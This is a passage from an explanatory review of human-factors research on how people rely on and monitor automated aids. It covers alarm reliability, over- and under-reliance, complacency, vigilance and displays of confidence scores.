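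People often keep using an aid whose reliability is below the supposed threshold. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), note that people can keep relying on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. Workload is a likely reason. Suppose the screener must also answer a radio, and with her attention divided she judges only 55% of bags correctly. A program that is right on 65% is then more accurate than she is, although she would beat it with her full attention. She may also accept a few extra errors on the bags to handle the radio well. Relying on the program makes her results worse when she has time to look properly but follows it anyway.

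A busy person may rely on a program more without trusting it more. Pearson (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human gave conflicting information. Trust in the tool fell as workload rose. If people still rely on automation when they are overloaded, it is probably because they have no better option.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) helps explain why there is no single threshold. Students had up to two seconds to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Some shapes were easy to classify, and others were close to the boundary. The students worked either alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, or with one that was right 50% of the time. Each aid had its own avatar, and the students received feedback after every shape.

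In the first experiment, the students used each aid in a separate session. They worked more slowly with the 50% aid than alone, while the 82% aid raised their accuracy on difficult shapes by only one or two percentage points. In the second experiment, the aids appeared in random order. The 82% aid again improved accuracy on difficult shapes, this time by a statistically significant amount, but made no significant difference on easy ones. The researchers discuss reliability as if it had no significant effect in the second experiment, which conflicts with the accuracy results they report.

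The simple rule predicts this difference between easy and difficult shapes. An aid that is right 82% of the time is of little use to someone who is nearly always right on her own, but it can help when she is close to guessing. The break-even point therefore depends on the person and the case as well as the agent.

The first experiment probably understates over-reliance. The researchers excluded four of the 36 students for getting fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong. They took these low scores as a sign that the students weren't engaged, but heavy reliance on the aid would produce the same result. Even among the remaining students, wrong advice from the 82% aid lowered accuracy, while wrong advice from the 50% aid had no clear effect, evidently because the students had learned to discount it.

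Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time on a single task. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance. So when people have only one task, a poor aid may be useless but do no harm beyond taking time to read.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A single reliability figure is least informative when an agent fails in some kinds of cases but not others. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) studied such systematic failures in 60 simulated command-and-control teams. Each team, made up of one human operator and two software agents, had to detect and respond to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. After each scenario, the operator answered questions testing their awareness of the situation, then rated the workload.

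Teams with experienced operators accepted significantly fewer inappropriate recommendations than teams with inexperienced ones. Team performance and how often operators corrected bad recommendations also depended on whether operators knew how reliable the agents were and on the proportion of tasks on which the agents were unreliable. Fan and colleagues concluded that even a minimal basis for understanding when to trust an agent helps operators make better decisions.

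They treated these results as evidence about trust, although they inferred trust from what the operators did. The results bear more directly on how well operators told good recommendations from bad ones. Accepting fewer bad recommendations isn't enough to show that they did this well, because an operator who rejected everything would accept none. The better team performance is more persuasive, since a team whose operator rejected good advice along with bad would have lost the benefit of having agents.

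### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with alarms from reliance on their silence, and argued that each responds to a different error. False alarms make people slower or less willing to respond to the next alarm. Misses make them less willing to rely on silence, so they spend more time watching the raw data. Lowering an alarm's threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms, so designers who do this should expect operators to comply less and rely on silence more.

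The effect on the operator's other work is harder to predict. Fewer misses let her concentrate on that work, but more alarms interrupt it more often. Researchers test which matters more by giving people two tasks at once, and Rein and colleagues' data include two such experiments in simulated aircraft. For two comparisons, the last column of the table shows how each aid affected performance on a secondary task, relative to no aid. A negative number means people did worse with the aid.

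| Experiment and reliability | Aid's errors | Dangers detected | Alarms that were true | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Wickens (2006), 64% | Mostly false alarms | 94% | 67% | −0.78, −0.42 |
| Dixon and Wickens (2006), 64% | Mostly misses | 67% | 94% | −0.43, −0.68 |
| Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), 60% | False alarms only | 100% | 56% | −2.23, −2.37 |
| Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), 60% | Misses only | 20% | 100% | −1.01, +0.37 |

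False alarms did much more damage than misses in the second experiment, but neither was clearly worse in the first. Wickens and Colcombe found an advantage for false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on target, a task that resembles controlling an aircraft, while they watched a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. An alert warned them of conflicts and was right for 60 of every 80 aircraft. The 20 errors were ten misses and ten false alarms in their first experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in their second. When there were more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less, but they tracked the cursor better and identified conflicts more accurately.

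The pilots' slower responses may even have helped, because an aircraft's path becomes easier to judge as it gets closer. The alert was also fairly believable, since about 72% of its alarms were true, compared with 56% for the worst aid in the table. A moderate number of false alarms may therefore harm performance less than the misses they replace, while a very large number harms it more. This is only a plausible reading, because the experiments differed in several other ways. When Rein and colleagues compared false-alarm rates across all their studies, more false alarms seemed to go with worse performance, but the trend reversed once they removed four extreme results.

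The evidence is also mixed on whether compliance and reliance on silence are separate behaviours. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, gave 88 people a flight task and a signalling system that was right 90% or 60% of the time. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. False alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance on silence, as Meyer's account predicts. But Meyer and colleagues (2014) found that false alarms could affect both. One reason may be that people notice a false alarm more easily than a miss, so it can lower their opinion of the whole system.

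People may also be more sensitive to errors when an alarm system stays silent. When Gérard and Manzey (2010) reduced the share of true alarms from 90% to 70%, people acted on alarms without checking roughly 25% less often. Reducing the share of correct silences from 98% to 93% had about the same effect on how often people relied on silence without checking. A wrong silence means an undetected danger, and Gérard and Manzey suggest that people try hard to avoid that kind of error.

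### When most alarms are false

When weapons are rare, even a program much better than the one in the earlier examples gives mostly false alarms. Suppose it marks 90% of dangerous bags and only 10% of harmless ones. Suppose also that 2% of bags are dangerous. Of every 1,000 bags, 20 are dangerous and the program marks 18 of them. It also marks 98 of the 980 harmless ones. The chance that a marked bag is dangerous is

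18 / (18 + 98) = 15.5%

The program is right about 900 of the 1,000 bags, but more than five in six of its alarms are false. The absence of an alarm is very informative, since 882 of the 884 unmarked bags are harmless. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the conflict alarms in some air traffic control systems may also be false.

Whether the screener should respond to such alarms depends on how bad each type of error is. If she has nothing else to go on, acting on all 116 alarms means 98 needless searches and 18 dangers caught. This is worthwhile if missing a danger is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a needless search (98 divided by 18). Missing a danger in an airport is obviously worse than that, so she should open every marked bag. A factory operator with equally unreliable alarms should ignore them all if the only possible response is to stop the production line and a fault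 costs about twice as much as the stoppage.

People often respond to some alarms and ignore others. In experiments such as those of Bliss and colleagues (1995), some people responded to roughly the same proportion of alarms as were true, a habit psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. A screener who opened 18 of the 116 marked bags at random would expect to find about three of the 18 dangerous ones. Ignoring most alarms makes sense only if she has some other way to choose which ones to answer. For example, she may be able to dismiss most of them after a quick look at the X-ray image. An observer who counted only her responses might then wrongly conclude from her low rate of compliance that she distrusted the program.

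### Under-reliance and over-reliance

There is good evidence that people underuse reliable agents. McCarley (2020) gave people an aid that showed how certain it was and could tell signals from noise well enough to be right about 93% of the time if it made both kinds of error equally often. People using it did far worse than they could have, and they combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of humans combined theirs. Bartlett and McCarley describe similar results with other aids.

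One explanation is that people underestimate how good the agent is. Johnson, in *Type of automation failure*, found that perceived reliability is often lower than actual reliability. The "perfect automation schema" would explain this, but an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers gives another reason to doubt that account. They told different groups that an aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, when it was right 75% of the time for every group. The groups told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while the group told 90% came closer to the true figure. If disappointed expectations caused the underestimate, the group with the highest expectations should have underestimated the aid the most.

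People tend to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether to stake a bonus on an algorithm's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

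Self-confidence can also make people rely less on automation, even if they don't dislike machines. De Vries and colleagues found that the difference between people's trust in the automation and their self-confidence strongly predicted whether they took control, and that people had a basic bias towards trusting their own abilities. In a visual search experiment, Schwark and colleagues found that people used an aid more when told a task was difficult, whether or not it was. But they relied more on themselves when the supposedly difficult task also carried a higher reward.

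There is just as much evidence of over-reliance. People keep following aids they would do better to ignore. The students in the shape experiments made more mistakes when a generally reliable aid misled them, and Metzger and Parasuraman found that people with an imperfect aid could do worse than people with none.

These results fit together if people adjust their reliance too little when reliability changes. Under the simple rule, an operator who can't tell the agent's good answers from its bad ones should settle every disagreement in favour of whichever of them is more accurate. The small shift in switching in the Dalhousie experiment by Holland and colleagues suggests that people instead adjust gradually. A screener who is right on 70% of bags and gives way in half of all disagreements is under-relying on a program that is right 96% of the time, since she would be right more often if she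 always gave way. The same behaviour is over-reliance if the program is right only 60% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley similarly note that their participants' tendency to underuse the aid became more appropriate as the aid got worse.

Whether a study finds over-reliance or under-reliance depends heavily on how good the agent is compared with the people using it. A study is likely to find under-reliance if it pairs novices with an excellent agent, and over-reliance if it pairs competent people with a mediocre one. People tend to follow an agent more when their workload is high and less when they are confident in their own ability. Time pressure doesn't remove under-reliance, however. Rieger and Manzey found that an aid offset some of the harm from time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

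### Does trust carry the effect of reliability?

Lee and See's account suggests that people trust a more reliable agent more, and that this trust leads them to rely on it more. Researchers call trust a mediator if reliability affects reliance through it. To test for mediation, they vary the agent's reliability, measure trust and reliance, and estimate how much of reliability's effect on reliance occurs through trust.

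In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response*, Chancey (2013) noted that several early studies that accounted for the order in which trust and behaviour changed had failed to confirm that trust mediates the effect of a system's characteristics on behaviour. He concluded that other mediators might predict behaviour better than trust, and warned against treating behaviour as a measure of trust.

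The later experiment, with 88 people, found that the role of trust depends on the type of error. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the analysis favoured the conclusion that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance on silence. Chancey and Handley argue that trust matters only when a person faces an obvious choice and has something to lose. An operator has to decide how to respond to an alarm, but she can come to rely on silence without considering whether she trusts it. The experiment also gave some support to the claim about risk, because when the researchers separated trust in the system's performance, process and purpose, the individual components mediated the effect of false alarms only in the high-risk group. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), adds that the effect began with trust in performance and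 passed from there to the other two.

Hussein and colleagues (2020) found clearer support for mediation. They varied the reliability of a simulated swarm of drones that searched for targets and recommended whether to collect each one, while 32 people supervised it. Trust explained a significant part of the effect of reliability on how often people followed the recommendations. This fits Chancey and Handley's argument, since every recommendation required a choice. Higher reliability made people accept more of the correct recommendations but reject fewer of the wrong ones. Their greater trust led them to follow the swarm more often overall, without making them better at recognising its mistakes.

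Neither experiment proves that trust causes reliance. The researchers controlled reliability but only measured trust, so people's estimates of the agent's accuracy could have determined both their trust ratings and their behaviour. An experiment that changed trust while the agent's record stayed the same would provide stronger evidence. A more immediate problem is that if operators come to rely on an alarm's silence for reasons other than trust, a trust questionnaire may not reveal that they have stopped looking at the raw data.

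## How people decide how often to check the agent

Someone who uses an agent also has to decide how closely to watch it. Drzakowski argued in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (2005) that using and monitoring are separate decisions, each with its own mistakes. An operator can leave a helpful agent switched off, or switch it on and fail to notice when it goes wrong.

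Drzakowski had 253 students play airport screeners for 20 minutes, searching X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. They gained 100 points for each weapon they caught and lost 100 for each one they missed. An automatic weapons detector could examine a bag in five seconds, and was right 85% of the time for some students and 65% for others. Students used it so little at first that Drzakowski changed the procedure and made it run on every bag for 124 of them, who could choose only whether to follow its recommendation. The other 129 chose whether to use the detector.

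When use was optional, students who trusted the detector more before the task used it more. Students whose trust was one standard deviation higher used it about a third of a standard deviation more. When use was compulsory, trust before the task didn't predict how often students disagreed with the detector or how many of its mistakes they overruled. Trust ratings from after the task did predict both, but students may have given the detector low ratings because they had just overruled it many times.

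Disagreement is a crude measure of monitoring, though. A student who studied every image carefully and agreed with the detector each time would count as not having monitored it at all. So the experiment shows that early trust can affect use of the detector without visibly affecting how many mistakes people catch, but trust may still affect how closely they look.

### When a check is worth making

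A check takes time, so it is worth making only if it saves more than it costs on average. It pays when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an agent fills in a company's purchase orders. An uncaught error takes 100 minutes of phone calls and returns to fix, and checking an order takes 2 minutes. If a check finds 80% of errors, checking saves time overall when the agent gets more than 2 / (0.8 × 100) = 2.5% of orders wrong. If a check finds only 20% of errors, that threshold rises to 2 / (0.2 × 100) = 10%.

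| Share of orders with an error | Average saving if the check finds 80% of errors | Average saving if it finds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| 2.5% | 2 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 5% | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10% | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 20% | 16 minutes | 4 minutes |

The share of errors a check catches matters as much as the agent's error rate. If an agent gets 5% of orders wrong, a two-minute skim that finds a fifth of the errors wastes time, but a thorough check that finds four-fifths is worth up to four minutes. The same arithmetic applies when an AI agent forces a check by requesting permission before it takes an action, which is called an approval prompt.

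By the same rule, some agents aren't worth checking at all. If the agent is right on 98% of orders, even the better check takes 2 minutes and saves only 1.6 on average. An operator who follows the rule will let through all 20 errors in every 1,000 orders. She isn't being complacent, which would mean checking less often than the agent's error rate and the stakes warrant.

She can do better if she has some idea which orders to doubt. Suppose 10 of every 100 orders look unusual, and these contain three-quarters of the errors. The error rate is then 15% among the unusual orders and about 0.6% among the rest. Checking only the unusual ones takes 20 minutes per 100 orders and saves 120 minutes on average, although checking every order would take more time than it saved.

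The rule leaves out what the operator learns from a check. If she never checks, she may not notice when the agent gets worse. Checking one random order in ten loses her little time, an average of 0.4 minutes per check while the agent is still 98% reliable, but it is a slow way to notice a change. If the agent's reliability falls to 90%, each check has an 8% chance of finding an error, so on average she will find her first one after about 125 orders.

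The person who checks the agent's work may not be the one who bears the loss when an error gets through. If the accounts department has to make the phone calls to fix an error, the operator saves two minutes by skipping a check and loses nothing herself.

### Missed failures in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the most influential experiment on how people monitor automation. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the engines for malfunctions, and they also had to catch any malfunction the program missed.

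In this experiment, reliability meant the percentage of malfunctions that the program detected. It stayed either high or low throughout for some people, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

When people did three jobs by hand, including monitoring an engine, they detected more than 70% of the malfunctions, according to a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. They did substantially worse when a program monitored the engine and they only had to catch its failures. After about 20 minutes, people were missing many more failures if the program's reliability was constant than if it varied. But when watching the program was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability.

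Parasuraman and his colleagues called the poor monitoring complacency. People probably have little reason to keep checking a program with constant high reliability, because its failures are so few and spread out that someone who looks away usually misses nothing. A program whose reliability varies has regular bad spells that remind people it can fail. As with the ship-sorting students, the effect of a bad spell may also last into the good spells that follow and keep people watching.

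High reliability can't fully explain the complacency in this experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues mainly reported a difference between constant and varying reliability, and some people in the constant condition had a program that was always poor. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, nevertheless describe the complacency as greatest when reliability was both high and constant.

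Later research supports much of the result. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but at every level of reliability they did worse than when they did the job by hand. Other researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, and people still missed its failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

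*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) suggests that ordinary learning may be enough to produce the effect. Its simulated network reproduces the basic result, the difference between constant and varying reliability, and the effect of occasionally handing the task back to the operator. Handing the task back is a more attractive remedy than making the agent erratic, because it keeps the operator involved without making the agent worse.

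### Is a missed failure proof of complacency?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. An operator with several jobs can't look at everything at once, so even if she divides her attention as well as possible, she will miss some failures. Suppose her best strategy is to glance at the engine display once every ten seconds. She will then miss 60% of warnings that last four seconds. To show that she was complacent, a researcher would have to show that she checked less often than the best rate.

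They also objected to the blame implied by the word. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, quotes their argument that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Some researchers define complacency by its outcome. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, for example, define it as an inability to detect an automation malfunction, so every missed failure would count as complacency, however often the person had checked.

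Accident investigators face a similar problem when they cite complacency, because the label fits so many cases that it explains little about any one of them. Aerossurance notes that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it analysed from 2005 onwards. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, proposed asking instead whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Under the checking rule, a person who failed to see the risk has underestimated the chance of an error, and better information about the agent would help. It would not help a person who accepted the risk, who may already know the chance of an error and think the loss tolerable.

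Eye-tracking studies partly address Moray and Inagaki's argument because they measure looking separately from detecting. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated task than people who caught them. In their 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues report that air traffic controllers and others also look at the raw data less when they have automation than when they work by hand. These results show that people shift their attention away from automated tasks, but this may be sensible, since looking less often than someone else doesn't necessarily mean looking too little.

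Eye movements can also overstate how closely people monitor an agent. People kept missing failures even when the automated task was in the middle of the screen, which suggests that they could look at a display without attending to it.

To say what counts as checking too little, researchers need to calculate the best rate. John Senders did this for instruments, using a theorem from communications engineering. If a reading fluctuates at up to W cycles per second, an observer must look at it at least 2W times per second to keep track of it. A needle that completes at most one swing every ten seconds therefore needs a look at least every five seconds. The theorem doesn't account for what else the observer has to do or how serious a missed change would be.

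*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model that assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and identifies the one with the lowest cost. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored at a higher cost, which supports the claim that they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers consider inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for their poor performance.

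In this model, the best way to divide attention was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This can be consistent with the checking rule, even though a higher error rate makes each check more valuable, because the rule gives the same result for any two agents whose error rates are both well above the break-even point. In the purchase-order example, the better check is worth doing on every order whether the agent gets 5% or 40% of them wrong. The two levels of reliability in the simulation may have been similar in this respect.

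There is good evidence that people look less at what they have automated, and some evidence that they look less than they should. The evidence that they become steadily more complacent over time is weaker.

### Questionnaires about complacency

Some researchers have tried to predict who will check too little. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, which asks people how far they agree with statements about automation, such as whether automatic landing systems have made flying safer. Merritt and colleagues point out that most of these statements concern trust rather than monitoring. Some refer to video recorders and library card catalogues, and the analysis behind the scale's four subscales used data from only 139 people.

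Drzakowski's students filled in this scale before they screened any bags. Those with higher scores trusted the detector slightly more at the start, but they didn't disagree with it less often or overrule fewer of its mistakes. Her students had only one task, however, and complacency appears mainly when people have several.

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items and tested them on 475 people online. The items formed two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about the need to monitor it. Only the monitoring items predicted how often people said they would check automation in imaginary situations. The correlation was 0.42 in size, so the monitoring items accounted for about 18% of the variation in the answers.

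This is weak evidence about behaviour. Someone who has just agreed that monitoring is important will probably also say she would monitor a lot, but may still look away when she has other things to do. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking would be a stronger test.

### Why people stop noticing

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people with the work they do worst. Designers regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate, and with watching the automation in case it fails. Bainbridge held that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't watch it effectively for more than about half an hour.

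She also saw a difficulty that better concentration wouldn't solve. If designers installed a program because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right. In the checking rule, this lowers the chance that a check finds an error. An operator who stops making checks that never find anything may be responding sensibly to a job that nobody could do well.

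Monitoring is difficult partly because failures are rare. Grier (2003) notes that in laboratory studies of vigilance, meaning sustained watching for occasional signals, usually only 2% to 5% of events are signals, and the share in real work may be even lower. In their 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. Someone who used such a system for 2,000 hours a year over 40 years would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it fail.

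Performance also tends to decline the longer people watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025, *Beyond detection rate*). The University of Chichester reports that lifeguards' detection deteriorates significantly after 10 to 30 minutes of monitoring. Experienced lifeguards do better than novices, but their detection declines too. Performance can decline even when targets aren't extremely rare. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images, most shown for 0.8 seconds, and responded to any shown for 1.2 seconds. These targets made up 10% to 20% of the images, and detection still declined over time.

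When people detect fewer targets over time, they may be paying less attention, or they may have seen so few targets that they want stronger evidence before reporting one. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* describes a model that separates these possibilities. As people spent longer on the task, they had more lapses in which they only guessed, and they guessed less often that a target was present. Their judgements also became less noisy, which partly offset these changes and left a modest overall effect on their responses.

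Competing tasks probably matter more in the experiments on automation. Merritt and colleagues quote the 2010 review's conclusion that operators favour their manual tasks over the automated one. This makes sense, because neglecting the steering has an immediate visible result, while neglecting a reliable program usually has none. But the operator may stay with the other task for too long. Gouraud and colleagues' review cites the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011, whose crew were so occupied with a red light in the cockpit that they didn't notice the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

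### Mind wandering

People can also stop paying attention when they have nothing else to do. Gouraud and colleagues reviewed studies that estimated people spend 24% to 60% of their time mind wandering, or thinking about something unrelated to the task. In one of these studies, Casner and Schooler had pilots fly simulated approaches. When the automation did more and the pilots didn't need to interact with it, they tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead.

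If people's minds wander because they trust the automation, their minds should wander more when it is more reliable. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this with 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The volunteers supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, and pressed a button to prevent a collision if it turned the wrong way. The autopilot made 5 errors in 67 manoeuvres on one day and 27 on another. About every two minutes, a second screen showed a question about where the volunteers' attention had been.

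The volunteers trusted the better autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average and the worse one 2.9. But their minds wandered to unrelated matters about equally often with both. Unrelated thoughts increased more clearly over time, from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Just before people reported such thoughts, their pupils were smaller and they blinked more than when they were focused, which suggests they were taking in less of what was on the screen.

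With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect of reliability. The volunteers were also new to the task, and Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may take longer to develop. Still, the difference in reliability was large, and it clearly changed trust.

The volunteers caught most of the autopilot's errors even though their minds wandered. On average, they detected 4.6 of the better autopilot's 5 errors and 23.4 of the worse one's 27. (The paper assigns these figures to the opposite conditions, which is impossible because the better autopilot made only 5 errors.) This fits the earlier finding that people monitor well when they have only one task. Having to acknowledge each manoeuvre twice may also have kept them alert.

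People can miss an agent's errors because they turn to other work when the agent seems reliable, or because their thoughts drift while they are watching it. Telling operators more about the agent's error rate could help them divide their attention better, but it would probably do little for someone who is bored after 40 minutes of watching. Shorter monitoring periods or a more active role are more likely to help a bored operator.

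### Training with deliberate failures

If people check too little because they have never seen the agent fail, trainers can show them failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some people experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while others only heard that it might fail.

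People who had experienced missed alarms checked for faults more carefully while the aid was silent. They also made fewer omission errors (failing to act because the aid has raised no alarm). But they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and they were just as likely to make commission errors (following a wrong recommendation).

The training seems to have taught people about one kind of failure without making them more cautious about the aid in general. This resembles what Lee and See call functional specificity. It would be sensible if an aid that misses faults were no more likely to misdiagnose them. Another possible reason is that checking a diagnosis takes more effort than looking for a fault. Either way, trainers can't assume that staging one kind of failure will prepare people for another. Experiencing the failure also had an effect that a warning alone did not.

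Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had seen. Experiencing failures had the stronger effects. The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey is more pessimistic about training, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, its term for the omission and commission errors that people make with imperfect decision aids. That conclusion fits the commission errors in Bahner and colleagues' experiment better than the omission errors, which became less frequent.

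The benefit of this training may also fade once people return to an agent that rarely fails. The students who sorted ships had a slow learning rate of about 0.03. At that rate, a failure during training would lose about 95% of its influence on a person's estimate after 100 further cases. People may remember a dramatic failure for longer than this calculation suggests, but the possible fading is still a reason to repeat the training or to plant errors in live work as well.

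## How a displayed confidence score changes reliance and checking

In the purchase-order example, checking every order took more time than it saved, while checking only the unusual ones was well worth it. But the operator had to spot the unusual orders herself. An agent that shows a confidence score with each answer can do some of this sorting for her. Knowing the agent's overall reliability doesn't help her choose which orders to check, because that figure is the same for every order.

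Suppose an agent is right on 80 of 100 cases. It shows high confidence on 60 of them and is right on 57 (95%). It shows low confidence on the other 40 and is right on 23 (57.5%), so those 40 cases contain 17 of its 20 errors. An operator with time to check 40 cases will come across 17 errors if she checks the low-confidence ones, but only about 8 if she picks cases at random.

She still has to do better than the agent on those cases. Suppose she answers all 40 herself and leaves the rest to the agent. If she gets 70% of her 40 right, the two together get 85 cases right. If she gets only 55% right, they get 79, which is fewer than the agent gets alone.

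| | High-confidence cases right (of 60) | Low-confidence cases right (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Operator takes over the low-confidence cases and is right on 70% | 57 | 28 | 85 |
| Operator takes over the low-confidence cases and is right on 55% | 57 | 22 | 79 |
| Same as the second row, but the scores are unrelated to accuracy | 48 | 28 | 76 |

The scores help only if they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, the agent is right 80% of the time at both levels of confidence, so the operator replaces good answers with worse ones.

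The operator must also know something that the agent doesn't, and her overall accuracy won't show whether she does. Two operators might each be right on 70% of cases. One is equally accurate on high-confidence and low-confidence cases, and she raises the combined accuracy of operator and agent to 85%. The other finds the same cases hard as the agent does, so she is right on 80% of the high-confidence cases but 55% of the low-confidence ones, and she lowers the combined accuracy to 79%.

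An operator who can't solve a case may still recognise a bad answer. If she spots and corrects 30% of the agent's low-confidence errors, and leaves its right answers alone, she raises accuracy by about five percentage points. So it's often safer for her to treat a low score as a reason to check the agent's answer than as a reason to discard it.

### Pilots and an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and ice on the wings calls for a different response from ice on the tail. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Some had no aid, while others had an aid with either a status display or a command display. Accurate information from either aid helped, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display.

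McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether confidence information would help pilots know when to doubt a decision aid. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect icing and advise on it. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence.

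Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, even though the experimenters had told the other group its overall accuracy. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives that figure as 70% and reports that the group without updates made twice as many errors on the main task. That group also followed the aid more often when they shouldn't have, especially when busy.

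The reversals may explain why the pilots gained from the scores. A pilot can see whether the aircraft is recovering, which is evidence the aid may not have had when it gave its advice. A low score gives her a reason to take that evidence seriously.

The experiment can't show that the score for the current trial alone accounted for the results because, according to Price, the display included confidence for the previous four trials. It also doesn't show how the scores affected monitoring of other things. The pilots had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and both groups missed it every time. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the scores didn't demand extra attention. Price objects that when everyone misses the failure, the result can't show whether one display is more demanding than another.

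### Which likelihood to show

A single reliability figure can hide large differences in how reliable an agent's possible answers are. For example, one rifle-mounted device signals to whoever is in a soldier's sights, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. No reply means that the target is either an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

Suppose 80% of the transponders work, and the soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies. He gets 40 replies, all from friends, and 60 silences, of which 50 (83%) come from enemies. On another day he meets 90 friends and 10 enemies. Now he gets 28 silences, and only 10 (36%) come from enemies. If he treats every silence as an enemy, the device's reliability falls only from 90% to 82%, but most of the people he would shoot at are on his own side. He can't infer this from the overall reliability or the share of working transponders.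 He needs to know how likely it is that a silence means an enemy in his present situation.

An alarm with several levels can give an operator this kind of information. Researchers call it a likelihood alarm. Recall the baggage program that raised 116 alarms per 1,000 bags, of which only 18 were true. Suppose it now shows a red frame when the evidence is strong and an amber one when it is weak:

| | Dangerous bags | Harmless bags | Share of alarms that are true |
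|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Red | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Amber | 6 | 86 | 6.5% |

Splitting the alarms into two levels makes them more useful, even though the program detects nothing new. The factory operator in the earlier example should have ignored every alarm, because a fault cost only about twice as much as a needless stoppage. With two levels, she should stop the line for red alarms, half of which are true, and ignore the amber ones. The airport screener should still open every marked bag, but she can open the red ones first.

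Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), tested a graded confidence signal on 41 students who searched simulated radar images for a hidden target. Each image appeared for one second. An aid then reported a target with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence, shown as a number on a red, orange or yellow bar. For some images, the students had no aid. The scores were accurate, so 75% of the images with a score of 75% contained a target.

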